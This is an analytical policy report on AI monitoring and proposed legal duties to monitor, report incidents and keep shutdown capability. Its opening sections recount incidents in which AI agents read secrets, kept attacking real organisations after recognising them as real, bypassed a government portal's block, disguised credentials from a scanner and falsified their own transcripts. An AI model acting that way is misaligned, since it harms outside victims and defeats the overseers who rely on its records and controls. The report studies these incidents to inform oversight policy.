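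The agents also moved faster than the people responding to them. On 19 July the alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained control of a cluster of research machines.

#### Would monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway.

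But this claim was made in hindsight, after OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this sort of behaviour. Someone would also have had to act on an alert, and on 27 June no one did. The result may not hold for later models either, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do, and a classifier that blocks hacking would have distorted the results. That is a good reason to turn off blocking but a much weaker one to go without monitoring, because a monitor that only reads the record and alerts a person doesn't affect the results unless someone decides to stop the run.

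The agents' attempts to falsify their own records are a harder problem. METR found that agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such changes, all small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps those logs separately from the transcripts METR examined, but this is not clear from either account. If agents could falsify the logs, a monitor that relied on those logs would miss the actions it was meant to detect.

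METR's review also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They did not examine how the company had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes were adequate, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

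OpenAI has since made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models like Astra, the rule covers any use with tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also paused some of its training. The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, whereas the default on 27 June was to continue.

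### Intrusions found months later

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April.

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, this was false. Claude therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. The three models involved behaved differently once the evidence suggested otherwise:

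- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model recognised at some point that the system was real, and it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company, and Claude used credentials from that company to go further into its systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
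- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The evidence was already in its records, because in each incident the model had written down doubts about whether its targets were real. But Anthropic's usual classifiers and misuse monitoring were off during these runs, and nobody had read the transcripts closely enough to notice. Once Anthropic looked, it found the evidence in about a day. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The company has promised wider continuous monitoring of its test transcripts and stricter checks on contractors.

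The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned clients in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. That was reasonable at the time, but Meta and Google have since made similar disclosures, which makes it harder to treat the problem as limited to two companies.

Anthropic sent its notices three days after it found the intrusions, while OpenAI took about four weeks in the Medicare case. OpenAI was training a model to answer questions about Australian health data and public spending. On 18 June, a statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia blocked an agent's request for information, and the agent got around the block and opened non-public files (BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*). The portal holds aggregated statistics,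 and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test records after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement and Guardian reporting, the notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September and informed the country's cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details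 on 22 September. OpenAI says it had meant to send a full account after its investigation, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

OpenAI took about eight of the twelve weeks to learn of the breach, and better monitoring might have shortened that time. The remaining weeks were a reporting delay, which no classifier could have reduced. The Australian side then took another twelve days to ask for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and texts, also describes delays in Canberra.

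### Most of the cases fall outside a rule about release

Only the espionage campaign involved customers using a released product. The long-running model was deployed internally, and the other three cases arose in testing or training. A duty to monitor models offered to the public would therefore not have covered the tests and training that led to the intrusions into Hugging Face, the three organisations in Anthropic's review, or the Australian portal.

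The wording of such a duty matters because OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol to customers while running copies of it in tests with reduced safeguards. A law covering every use of a released model would have applied to those copies, but one covering only the service sold to customers would not have. Neither law would have applied to the unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

The public versions also had stronger safeguards. Anthropic says those on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. These are the companies' own estimates, but they suggest that a rule limited to released products would mostly require monitoring where these two developers already do it.

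### Why most flags are false

Monitoring the public has a different problem. Serious misuse is so rare among the large number of ordinary requests that most messages flagged by even a very accurate monitor will be harmless (the base-rate problem).

OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users. The other numbers here are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose each user sends ten messages a week, and one message in ten million is seriously harmful. That makes 12 billion messages a week, of which 1,200 are harmful. A first monitor flags 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second, slower check then keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

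| Stage | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages in a week | 1,200 | About 12 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the first check | 1,188 | About 12 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| After the second check | About 1,129 | About 120,000 | About 1 in 107 |

The chance that a flagged message is harmful is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful messages that the monitor flags, and *f* is the share of harmless messages that it flags. When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. Raising the first monitor's detection rate from 99% to 100% would find 12 more harmful messages, while halving its false-flag rate would remove six million false flags.

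People could not review every message flagged by the first check alone. At an assumed five minutes per flag, 12 million flags would take a million hours a week, or 25,000 full-time reviewers. After the second check, review would take about 10,000 hours a week, or 250 reviewers, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford. But each reviewer would see about 106 harmless messages for every harmful one, and people doing such work tend to lose concentration. Flags would arrive at about 720 an hour, so reviewers could not check them before the model answered. Software would have to block answers without human review, and people could at best correct mistakes afterwards.

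These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If one message in 100,000 were harmful, nearly half the flags left after the second check would be correct. But the example also assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, which is optimistic. If one classifier wrongly flags a virologist's question, another often will too. If the second check kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, reviewers would face 1.2 million of them.

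Counting flags by account removes most false alarms. A harmless user who sends ten messages in a week has about a 1% chance of getting one false flag, but only about one chance in eight million of getting three or more. Across 1.2 billion users, that comes to roughly 140 accounts, which a small team could examine properly. An attacker who sends a hundred harmful requests from one account would collect about 99 flags. This is one reason account monitoring works well against a long campaign like the espionage case. It is much less effective against someone who needs only one dangerous answer or who spreads requests over many accounts. The estimate of 140 accounts assumes that false flags are spread randomly across users, but they would cluster on virologists and security researchers.

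The number of flags is much more manageable inside a company. If the same first check had wrongly flagged 0.1% of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, it would have produced about 141 false flags alongside the six runs that mattered. People could review that many, even though a test run takes far longer to read than a chat message. But METR had about 1,300 long transcripts from the Hugging Face breach and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

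## The argument for requiring monitoring, and the objections

The case for a legal duty to monitor rests on four premises:

1. Some dangerous behaviour appears only when a model is in use.
2. Monitors find enough of it, early enough, for someone to act.
3. Without a duty, developers would monitor too little or unevenly.
4. The cost in privacy, money and access is smaller than the harm avoided.

The argument for the duty depends on all four claims. If every developer already monitored well, for instance, there would be little reason to pass a law even if the other three claims were true.

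### Some dangers appear only in use

Testing before release covers far fewer conversations than public use. Suppose a developer runs *n* test conversations and none produces a seriously harmful answer. If the true rate of such answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. So 100,000 such tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 in 100,000. At the 12 billion messages a week assumed in the earlier example, a rate just below that would still mean about 360,000 seriously harmful answers a week.

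Drug regulators have the same problem. A trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure can't rule out a rate of one case in 2,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approving a drug. Ansari considers this the right model for tracking what AI systems can do, because it examines a system as people use it.

The comparison with drugs works for rare harms but fails in other ways. A doctor can report a drug that makes a patient ill, but someone who gets a model's help with a weapon won't report it, and the victims may never learn that a model was involved. Attackers also change their requests when a classifier blocks them, whereas side effects don't adapt. Drug regulators rely on reports rather than observing every patient, so the analogy supports a duty to report incidents better than a duty to check every conversation.

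Aircraft flight recorders are closer to logging. They record every flight, and investigators normally read the recording only after something goes wrong. But a plane crash is obvious, while nobody noticed Claude's intrusions into three organisations until Anthropic reread its own records. Pilots can't easily alter a flight recording, whereas METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had altered their transcripts. Flight recorders also capture pilots at work, while most chatbot logs contain users' conversations, which are more like those of passengers.

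Aviation's institutions may be a better model than its flight recorders. Ansari points out that airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies, and that reporting works best when it is kept separate from liability. Otherwise operators tend to suppress reports.

An opponent could say that the intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere began in testing or training, so developers need better tests rather than surveillance of the public. This is partly right, but the developers missed those intrusions, or learned of them late, largely because they weren't monitoring the tests properly. Better tests also can't reproduce millions of people trying to misuse a model, and OpenAI admits it probably couldn't reliably tell if GPT-6 Astra was underperforming on purpose. The premise holds if "use" includes use inside the company.

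### Finding a danger in time to act

The harm that monitoring prevents depends on the share of cases the monitor detects (*d*), the chance that someone acts on an alert (*a*), and how much of the harm is still to come when they do. If harm builds up evenly over time *T* and the response takes time *t*, monitoring prevents a fraction *d* × *a* × (1 − *t*/*T*) of it, or none if *t* is longer than *T*. The table uses invented numbers, with *d* at 90% throughout and *a* at 90% wherever a person has to respond.

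| Case | Time over which harm builds | Response time | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking campaign run from a public account | 30 days | 3 days | 73% |
| Agent stealing passwords, slow response | 6 hours | 5.5 hours | 7% |
| Agent stealing passwords, fast response | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 74% |
| One dangerous answer, reviewed by a person | Seconds | Hours | 0% |
| One dangerous answer, blocked by software | Seconds | Immediate | 90% |

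The main objection to the premise is that detection prevents no harm unless someone has the authority to act on it and does so in time. After OpenAI's alert of 27 June, *a* was effectively zero because staff let the test behind the Hugging Face breach continue, and a better detector would not have changed that. Other harms are complete before any review could begin. If a user already has instructions for making a pathogen, suspending their account doesn't take those instructions back.

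Supporters of a duty to monitor can answer that software should block the most dangerous answers automatically, and that staff should stop an agent by default when they can't quickly explain an alert. But automatic blocking would refuse some legitimate virologists, and stopping by default would interrupt expensive work for false alarms. Late detection still has some value, because a developer can warn victims and close the gap before the next attack, but it is less valuable than prevention. A law that only required developers to detect problems would therefore not be enough. It would also have to require someone with the authority to stop a model, and a time limit for deciding.

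### What a legal duty would add

The leading developers already monitor their public products, and Ansari finds that most of the technology needed for monitoring is in commercial use for billing, preventing abuse and managing capacity. A mandate might therefore do little more than add paperwork for careful companies.

Voluntary monitoring may not be enough, because the developer pays for the computing and loses customers who dislike false refusals, while much of the harm falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. Even OpenAI and Anthropic left important tests without their usual monitoring. Less careful companies may do worse, but it is hard to know how much worse because most of the good evidence comes from the companies that disclose the most. Voluntary commitments would not fix this because, according to Ansari, they create a minimum standard that binds only the companies that sign up.

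A law could also set common standards, but Ansari's comparison of cloud products suggests this would be difficult, because a rule requiring developers to filter outputs would mean something different for each company. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure. Anthropic applies its filters on its own servers. OpenAI runs classifiers internally and also offers a free moderation tool that customers have to call themselves. Google lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds in each of four categories of harm.

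A more detailed rule might freeze today's methods into law. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and warns that some emerging safety practices may undermine established ways of managing risk. If a 2025 law had required separate classifiers for prompts and answers, for example, it would have locked in a design that Anthropic soon replaced with a stronger one.

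Requiring chain-of-thought monitoring by law would be especially risky, because penalizing developers for each alarming passage in a model's reasoning would encourage them to train models to leave such passages out. Ansari thinks voluntary agreement suits this method better than legislation, partly because companies expose their models' reasoning in such different ways.

Legislators could avoid much of this by putting the required result in the law and the methods in guidance that a regulator updates. Bank regulators do something similar when they adjust the thresholds at which banks must report transactions. The result is hard to measure because the dangerous requests that a monitor misses don't appear in its records. Independent testers could send requests they know are dangerous, mixed with harmless ones that look similar, and count how many of each the monitor misclassifies. They would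 not need to read real users' conversations.

Outside access to records is probably the most useful thing a mandate could add. Outsiders now depend on what companies choose to publish. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, an August 2026 Washington Post story by Waldvogel and De Vynck, reports that OpenAI scans conversations and that its reviewers refer "imminent and credible" threats to the police, but a spokesperson declined to say how often. Access to records also poses the greatest danger to privacy, so the strongest reason for a mandate conflicts with the claim that its drawbacks are small.

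### What stored conversations expose

The civil-liberties objection concerns what people tell chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, gave three examples in December 2025: how to get abortion pills, protect yourself at a protest and escape an abusive relationship. Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) identifies four ways such a conversation can leave the company that stores it.

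The developer can decide that a conversation is alarming and report the user to the police. Christakis notes that the criteria for referral, the number of referrals and the error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. Most flags for rare harms are false, so innocent users depend on a review process that nobody outside the company can check to protect them.

**Government demands.** Investigators can get a warrant for one person's account, as they did in the first known federal warrant to OpenAI, which became public in 2025. They could also seek a "reverse" warrant to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, warns that such requests could become more common, as geofence warrants did. Geofence warrants, which seek to identify everyone who was near a given place, came to make up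 over a quarter of all US warrants Google received. Monitoring could make reverse warrants easier to carry out. If a company uses a classifier to score every conversation for signs of weapons or hacking, and keeps the scores, it has already done much of the sorting an investigator would want.

**Lawsuits.** In December 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations, mostly from people unconnected to the dispute. The demand later grew to more than 100 million, with identifying details removed. TechSpot reports that in another case, a judge ruled that the financial executive Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude about his defence were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and his lawyers hadn't told him to consult it.

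Blackmailers and foreign governments have reason to steal a large store of private conversations. Christakis lists earlier leaks through open databases, sharing features and stolen credentials, and expects agents that can read email and files to increase the risk.

Companies themselves can also find new uses for the data. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that leading developers use conversations to train models. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, with personalisation on by default, according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*.

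It is unclear how well American law protects users' chat logs. EFF says the Constitution requires a warrant for them, and Pfefferkorn argues that a 1986 law on stored communications does too. But in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found that federal courts had apparently not decided whether users can reasonably expect privacy in their chatbot histories. A month later the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, a geofence warrant case. The ruling doesn't mention AI, but Best Lawyers thinks it weakens the government's argument that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system.

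People may respond to monitoring by saying less. Christakis (2026), in Part 1 of the same study, argues that users who are unsure about confidentiality censor themselves or avoid the most valuable uses. EFF expects a similar chilling effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, but some of those harmed would be people who need help with something they can't safely discuss elsewhere.

Supporters of monitoring can fairly reply that much of this exposure exists anyway, because companies keep conversations so that users can return to them and the chatbot can remember them. A duty to monitor would add only the records and analysis that the law required. This might be a modest addition for a typical chatbot, but it could remove the main reason for using a service designed to keep little or nothing.

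### The wiretap precedent

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required US telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. Landau (2024) recounts in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* that the head of the FBI had told Congress the law would not reach the internet, but that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended it in 2005 to broadband providers and some internet calls. A divided appeals court upheld the extension.

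Security received less attention. Civil-liberties groups, including EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union, asked unsuccessfully in 1997 for a delay until the industry had settled its security procedures. When Landau met FCC staff in 2011, she found they had never considered requiring security tests of the switches. A former National Security Agency official told her that the agency had found problems in every such switch it tested. By then, intruders in Greece had used a similar wiretapping interface to listen to about 100 senior members of the government for ten months.

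In 2024 investigators found that hackers linked to China had broken into several US telephone companies, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers stole call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, and copied information covered by court-ordered requests. Landau explains that wiretap orders are valuable to a foreign government because they show which of its agents the Americans have identified. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, who had joined Landau in warning about such risks years earlier, told Congress that something like Salt Typhoon was "inevitable", according to The Washington Times (2025).

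CALEA's role in the breach is less clear than critics sometimes suggest. Landau thinks the law "almost certainly" led to it, and EFF says the hackers apparently used the path built for law enforcement. The official statement confirms what the hackers copied, but not how they got in. Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025) gives an official estimate of at least 600 affected organisations in more than 80 countries, whereas CALEA applies only in the United States. The hackers would probably have attacked telephone companies without the law, but the wiretap systems gave them something especially valuable to find.

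Unlike CALEA, a monitoring duty doesn't have to give the government access to company systems. Developers also have more reason to secure their monitors because they rely on them, whereas telephone companies had little use of their own for wiretapping software. But a list of flagged accounts, like a list of wiretap targets, would be useful to the people being watched. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign could have used one to learn which of its accounts Anthropic had noticed.

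CALEA also shows that a security requirement can be weaker than the access requirement it accompanies. After Salt Typhoon, the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks. Under new leadership, the FCC (2025) revoked that ruling in November, calling it "unlawful and ineffective" and saying that carriers had strengthened their security. The wiretapping requirement stayed in force. Legislators who require monitoring should therefore write the security rules into the same statute rather than leave a regulator to infer them.

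### Scanning on people's own devices

In 2021 Apple proposed to check photographs on its users' devices for known images of child sexual abuse. This is a form of *client-side scanning*, in which software on a person's own device searches for forbidden material before it is encrypted. That October, fourteen security researchers published *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a study of such systems, including Apple's. It concludes that client-side scanning is bulk interception carried out by software. The system can start with clearly illegal images, but only a policy decision stops a government from adding other material. Users can't check what the software searches for, criminals can learn to avoid detection, and attackers can exploit weaknesses in the device to misuse the scanner.

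Some of these objections apply to AI monitoring. Apple's system compared photographs with a list of known images. A chatbot monitor has no such list and must judge new text, so it will make more debatable mistakes, and a developer can widen its scope by retraining it. The objection about breaking encryption is much weaker, because an ordinary chatbot provider has to process a message to answer it. Abelson and colleagues treat scanning on a company's own servers as a different case, where customers agree to terms when they sign up. But they also say that what matters is whether people are meant to treat a system as a private space, whatever technology it uses. A chatbot used as a diary could meet that description.

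The objection becomes much stronger for services whose provider can't read the conversation. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its AI inside sealed hardware. This protects users from all four kinds of exposure that Christakis describes, but it stops Meta from stepping in to prevent harm. A broad monitoring law would either ban the mode or require a classifier inside the sealed hardware. If that classifier only blocked dangerous answers, nobody else would learn what the user had asked. If it reported users to Meta or the police, it would closely resemble the scanning that Abelson and colleagues oppose. Ansari suggests that secure hardware could in principle let an outsider verify that a check had run without revealing the text, but notes that no legal framework for this exists.

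An AI assistant built into a phone creates a separate problem if it can read messages that were meant to stay encrypted. EFF says such assistants should do this only if the user has opted in. A monitoring duty that covered these assistants would need the same limit.

### Four ways to reduce the privacy cost

Short retention is the best protection against warrants and theft, because nobody can seize or steal records that no longer exist. Google eventually stopped complying with geofence warrants by changing how it stored location data. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for 30 days by default. But limits like this often have large exceptions. IAPP found that companies may keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them, and in one case may keep flagged conversations for two years and their classifier scores for seven. Christakis adds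 that preservation demands can override deletion. Short retention also makes it harder to detect misuse that unfolds slowly.

A law could reduce this conflict by requiring companies to keep records of their own tests and training runs for a long time and records of public use for a short time. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic discovered months later came from those tests and training runs, whose records contain few private conversations.

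Aggregate analysis lets a company count flags by subject or by account without keeping the text. These counts are enough to show a regulator that a type of attack is growing, but they protect individuals less well. A count attached to an account still marks its owner as suspicious, and the owner may find it hard to dispute the count once the text is gone.

A law could also require developers to monitor only agents' actions, not speech. Checking whether an agent has tried to log in to someone else's server doesn't require anyone to read what its user wrote. This would cover most of the recent cases, in which agents broke into systems or got around restrictions. It would miss harms that consist only of words, such as weapons advice. Agents' actions can also be private, since a log of the medical appointments an agent booked may reveal as much as a conversation.

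**Independent audits** could show whether a developer follows its own limits on monitoring and whether its monitors work. Auditors would be another group who might see sensitive data, but using planted requests and made-up accounts reduces that risk. An audit should include an attempt to break into the stored records, a kind of test the FCC never required for wiretapping.

EFF's position is compatible with protections of this sort. EFF asks AI companies to keep less data, fight bulk orders, warn users about legal demands and publish how many they receive. It also wants privacy laws that limit what companies collect and keep. A duty to store conversations would conflict with these goals, but a duty to block a dangerous answer and then discard the text would not.

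### Open-weight developers and competition

A monitoring duty suits companies that run models on their own servers. The computing cost can be small, but each company also needs reviewers, investigators and secure storage, and a small company can't spread those costs over a billion users. Abelson and colleagues note that Facebook had 15,000 content moderators in 2021, which gives a sense of the possible scale.

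Open-weight developers can't monitor copies of their models that run on other people's machines. A law that made them responsible for every copy would effectively ban open-weight models. If the law exempted them, only closed developers would have to pay for monitoring, and some dangerous users would move to open models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and have asked for regulation, so it is reasonable to suspect that a monitoring law would serve their interests.

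Placing the duty on whoever runs the model for others would solve part of this. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model would have the same duty as a developer that hosts its own. This is practical because cloud companies already add their own checks. Google scans images sent to Claude models on its platform for suspected child abuse, separately from Anthropic's filters. It also logs prompts and responses for some powerful models for 60 days, regardless of what the developer does.

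People who run a model on their own computers would still fall outside the duty. Requiring a monitor on those computers would be client-side scanning. Ansari cites research arguing that restricting open-weight models without also controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. So the competition objection succeeds against a duty that applies wherever the model runs, but it is weaker against one that applies only when the model is offered as a service. The narrower duty would still burden closed developers more, but it would do so because they can act on what they see.

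### The narrowest duty that survives

A duty that took these objections seriously would have the following parts:

- It would apply to frontier developers, and to companies that host comparably capable models for others, whenever they run such a model. This would include training, testing and internal use.
- For agents, it would require monitoring of actions. For public conversations, it would require automatic blocking only for a short list of catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons.
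- Each company would name staff with the authority to stop a model, and they would have to stop it if they could not explain a serious alert within a set time.
- Companies would keep records of training and internal tests for at least a year. They would have to delete public conversations quickly unless a person had confirmed a serious flag.
- The law would give the government no new access to conversations. Investigators would need a warrant for a named account, and sealed services could block answers without reporting anyone.
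- Independent testers would check the monitors and the security of the records, and companies would publish error rates and the number of police referrals.
- A regulator would set the methods in guidance, and the law would expire unless legislators renewed it.

This duty would have applied to the tests and training behind the intrusions at Hugging Face, the three organisations in Anthropic's review and the Australian portal. It would do less about misuse like the 2025 espionage campaign, where a developer might need months of conversations to see the pattern. A company could still look for such patterns voluntarily within the retention limit, but would lose some older evidence.

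For open-weight models on private computers, the decision to release the weights would remain the only reliable point of control.

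## Laws and bills on monitoring, incident reports and shutdown

By December 2026 no legislature had passed a duty like that one. Existing laws and bills mix four duties, and a company can meet one without meeting the others. When the agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, a duty to monitor would have required OpenAI to have a tool that could notice the intrusion. A duty to report would have applied once the company knew about it. A duty to keep records would have ensured that the logs still existed in August, when staff went back through them. The fourth duty is to maintain a *shutdown capability*, the technical means to restrict, suspend or switch off a model.

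Reporting duties depend on monitoring because the deadline usually starts when the company discovers the incident. In the Australian case, a 15-day deadline would have started only in mid-August, about two months after the intrusion, and a company that had not looked for the intrusion would never have had to report it.

| Law or bill, and status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Main duties | Does internal use count? | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
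|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce risks, track and report incidents | Probably, but untested | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
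| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus registration | Yes | 72 hours, or 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027, partly from 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Yes | 72 hours, or 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | Providers of very large AI systems | Manage risks, monitor and respond to safety incidents | Apparently not | None | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
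| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Companies that earn at least $500 million from a costly AI system | Maintain a shutdown capability, report incidents | Unclear | 15 days | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (House bill) | Organisations that run AI agents | Guidance on tracking and monitoring agents | Yes | None | None in the sponsors' summary |

### The European Union and South Korea

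The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to test such a model, reduce its risks, secure it, and track, document and report serious incidents. The article does not specify classifiers or any other tool for monitoring a model in use.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 is more specific, but signing it is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way, and Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. Signatories commit to "post-market monitoring", which means gathering information after release to check whether a model's risks are still acceptable. The Code's examples include user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs. A separate measure lists filtering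 inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. A developer could comply by running classifiers as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but it could also argue that a different mix of measures was appropriate for its model.

The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must keep the incident documentation for at least five years.

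Kwon and Casper think these rules probably cover internal deployment, though indirectly. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Under a recital, a model also counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. If this reading holds, the Code's incident duty would apply even to a model that never reaches customers. But before an incident, regulators would mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes, because the detailed report on a model is due only when the company places it on the market.

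Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the provider, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

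South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. For systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, it requires providers to manage risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. This is closer to a monitoring duty than anything in the American state laws, but the Act lets companies choose their own tools, and enforcement is weak. Providers face a fine for defying a corrective order, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

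### Three American states, one template

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, which brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats the three laws as one template that has become a national standard in practice.

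All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They mainly require large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. California's law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. They include how the company identifies and responds to serious incidents, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The list has no separate item for monitoring deployed models.

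A framework can still create a monitoring duty indirectly, because a large developer has to comply with what it has written. Suppose a company promised chain-of-thought monitoring on every internal test. Running tests without it, as OpenAI did in July, would then break the law. A company that had promised only "appropriate oversight" could probably run the same tests legally. The first company could also drop its promise, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. These laws give a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

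The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* partly corrects for this by requiring large developers, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor could check that a promised monitor exists and is running. But the auditor measures compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a company could not fail the audit for never having promised a monitor.

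#### What a company has to report

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways, and three of them require actual harm:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to harm. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages property worth over $1 billion.
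- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of the five cases described earlier involved a known death or injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the last category could apply. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a login credential so that a scanner would not recognise it, which sounds like deception. But it openly explained what it was doing, so OpenAI could argue that the model had evaded the scanner without deceiving the company.

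The Hugging Face agents also altered some of their transcripts. The laws exclude behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but the exclusion probably would not apply here because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not the altering of transcripts. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that decided it did not would not have to file a report under either the 72-hour or the 15-day deadline.

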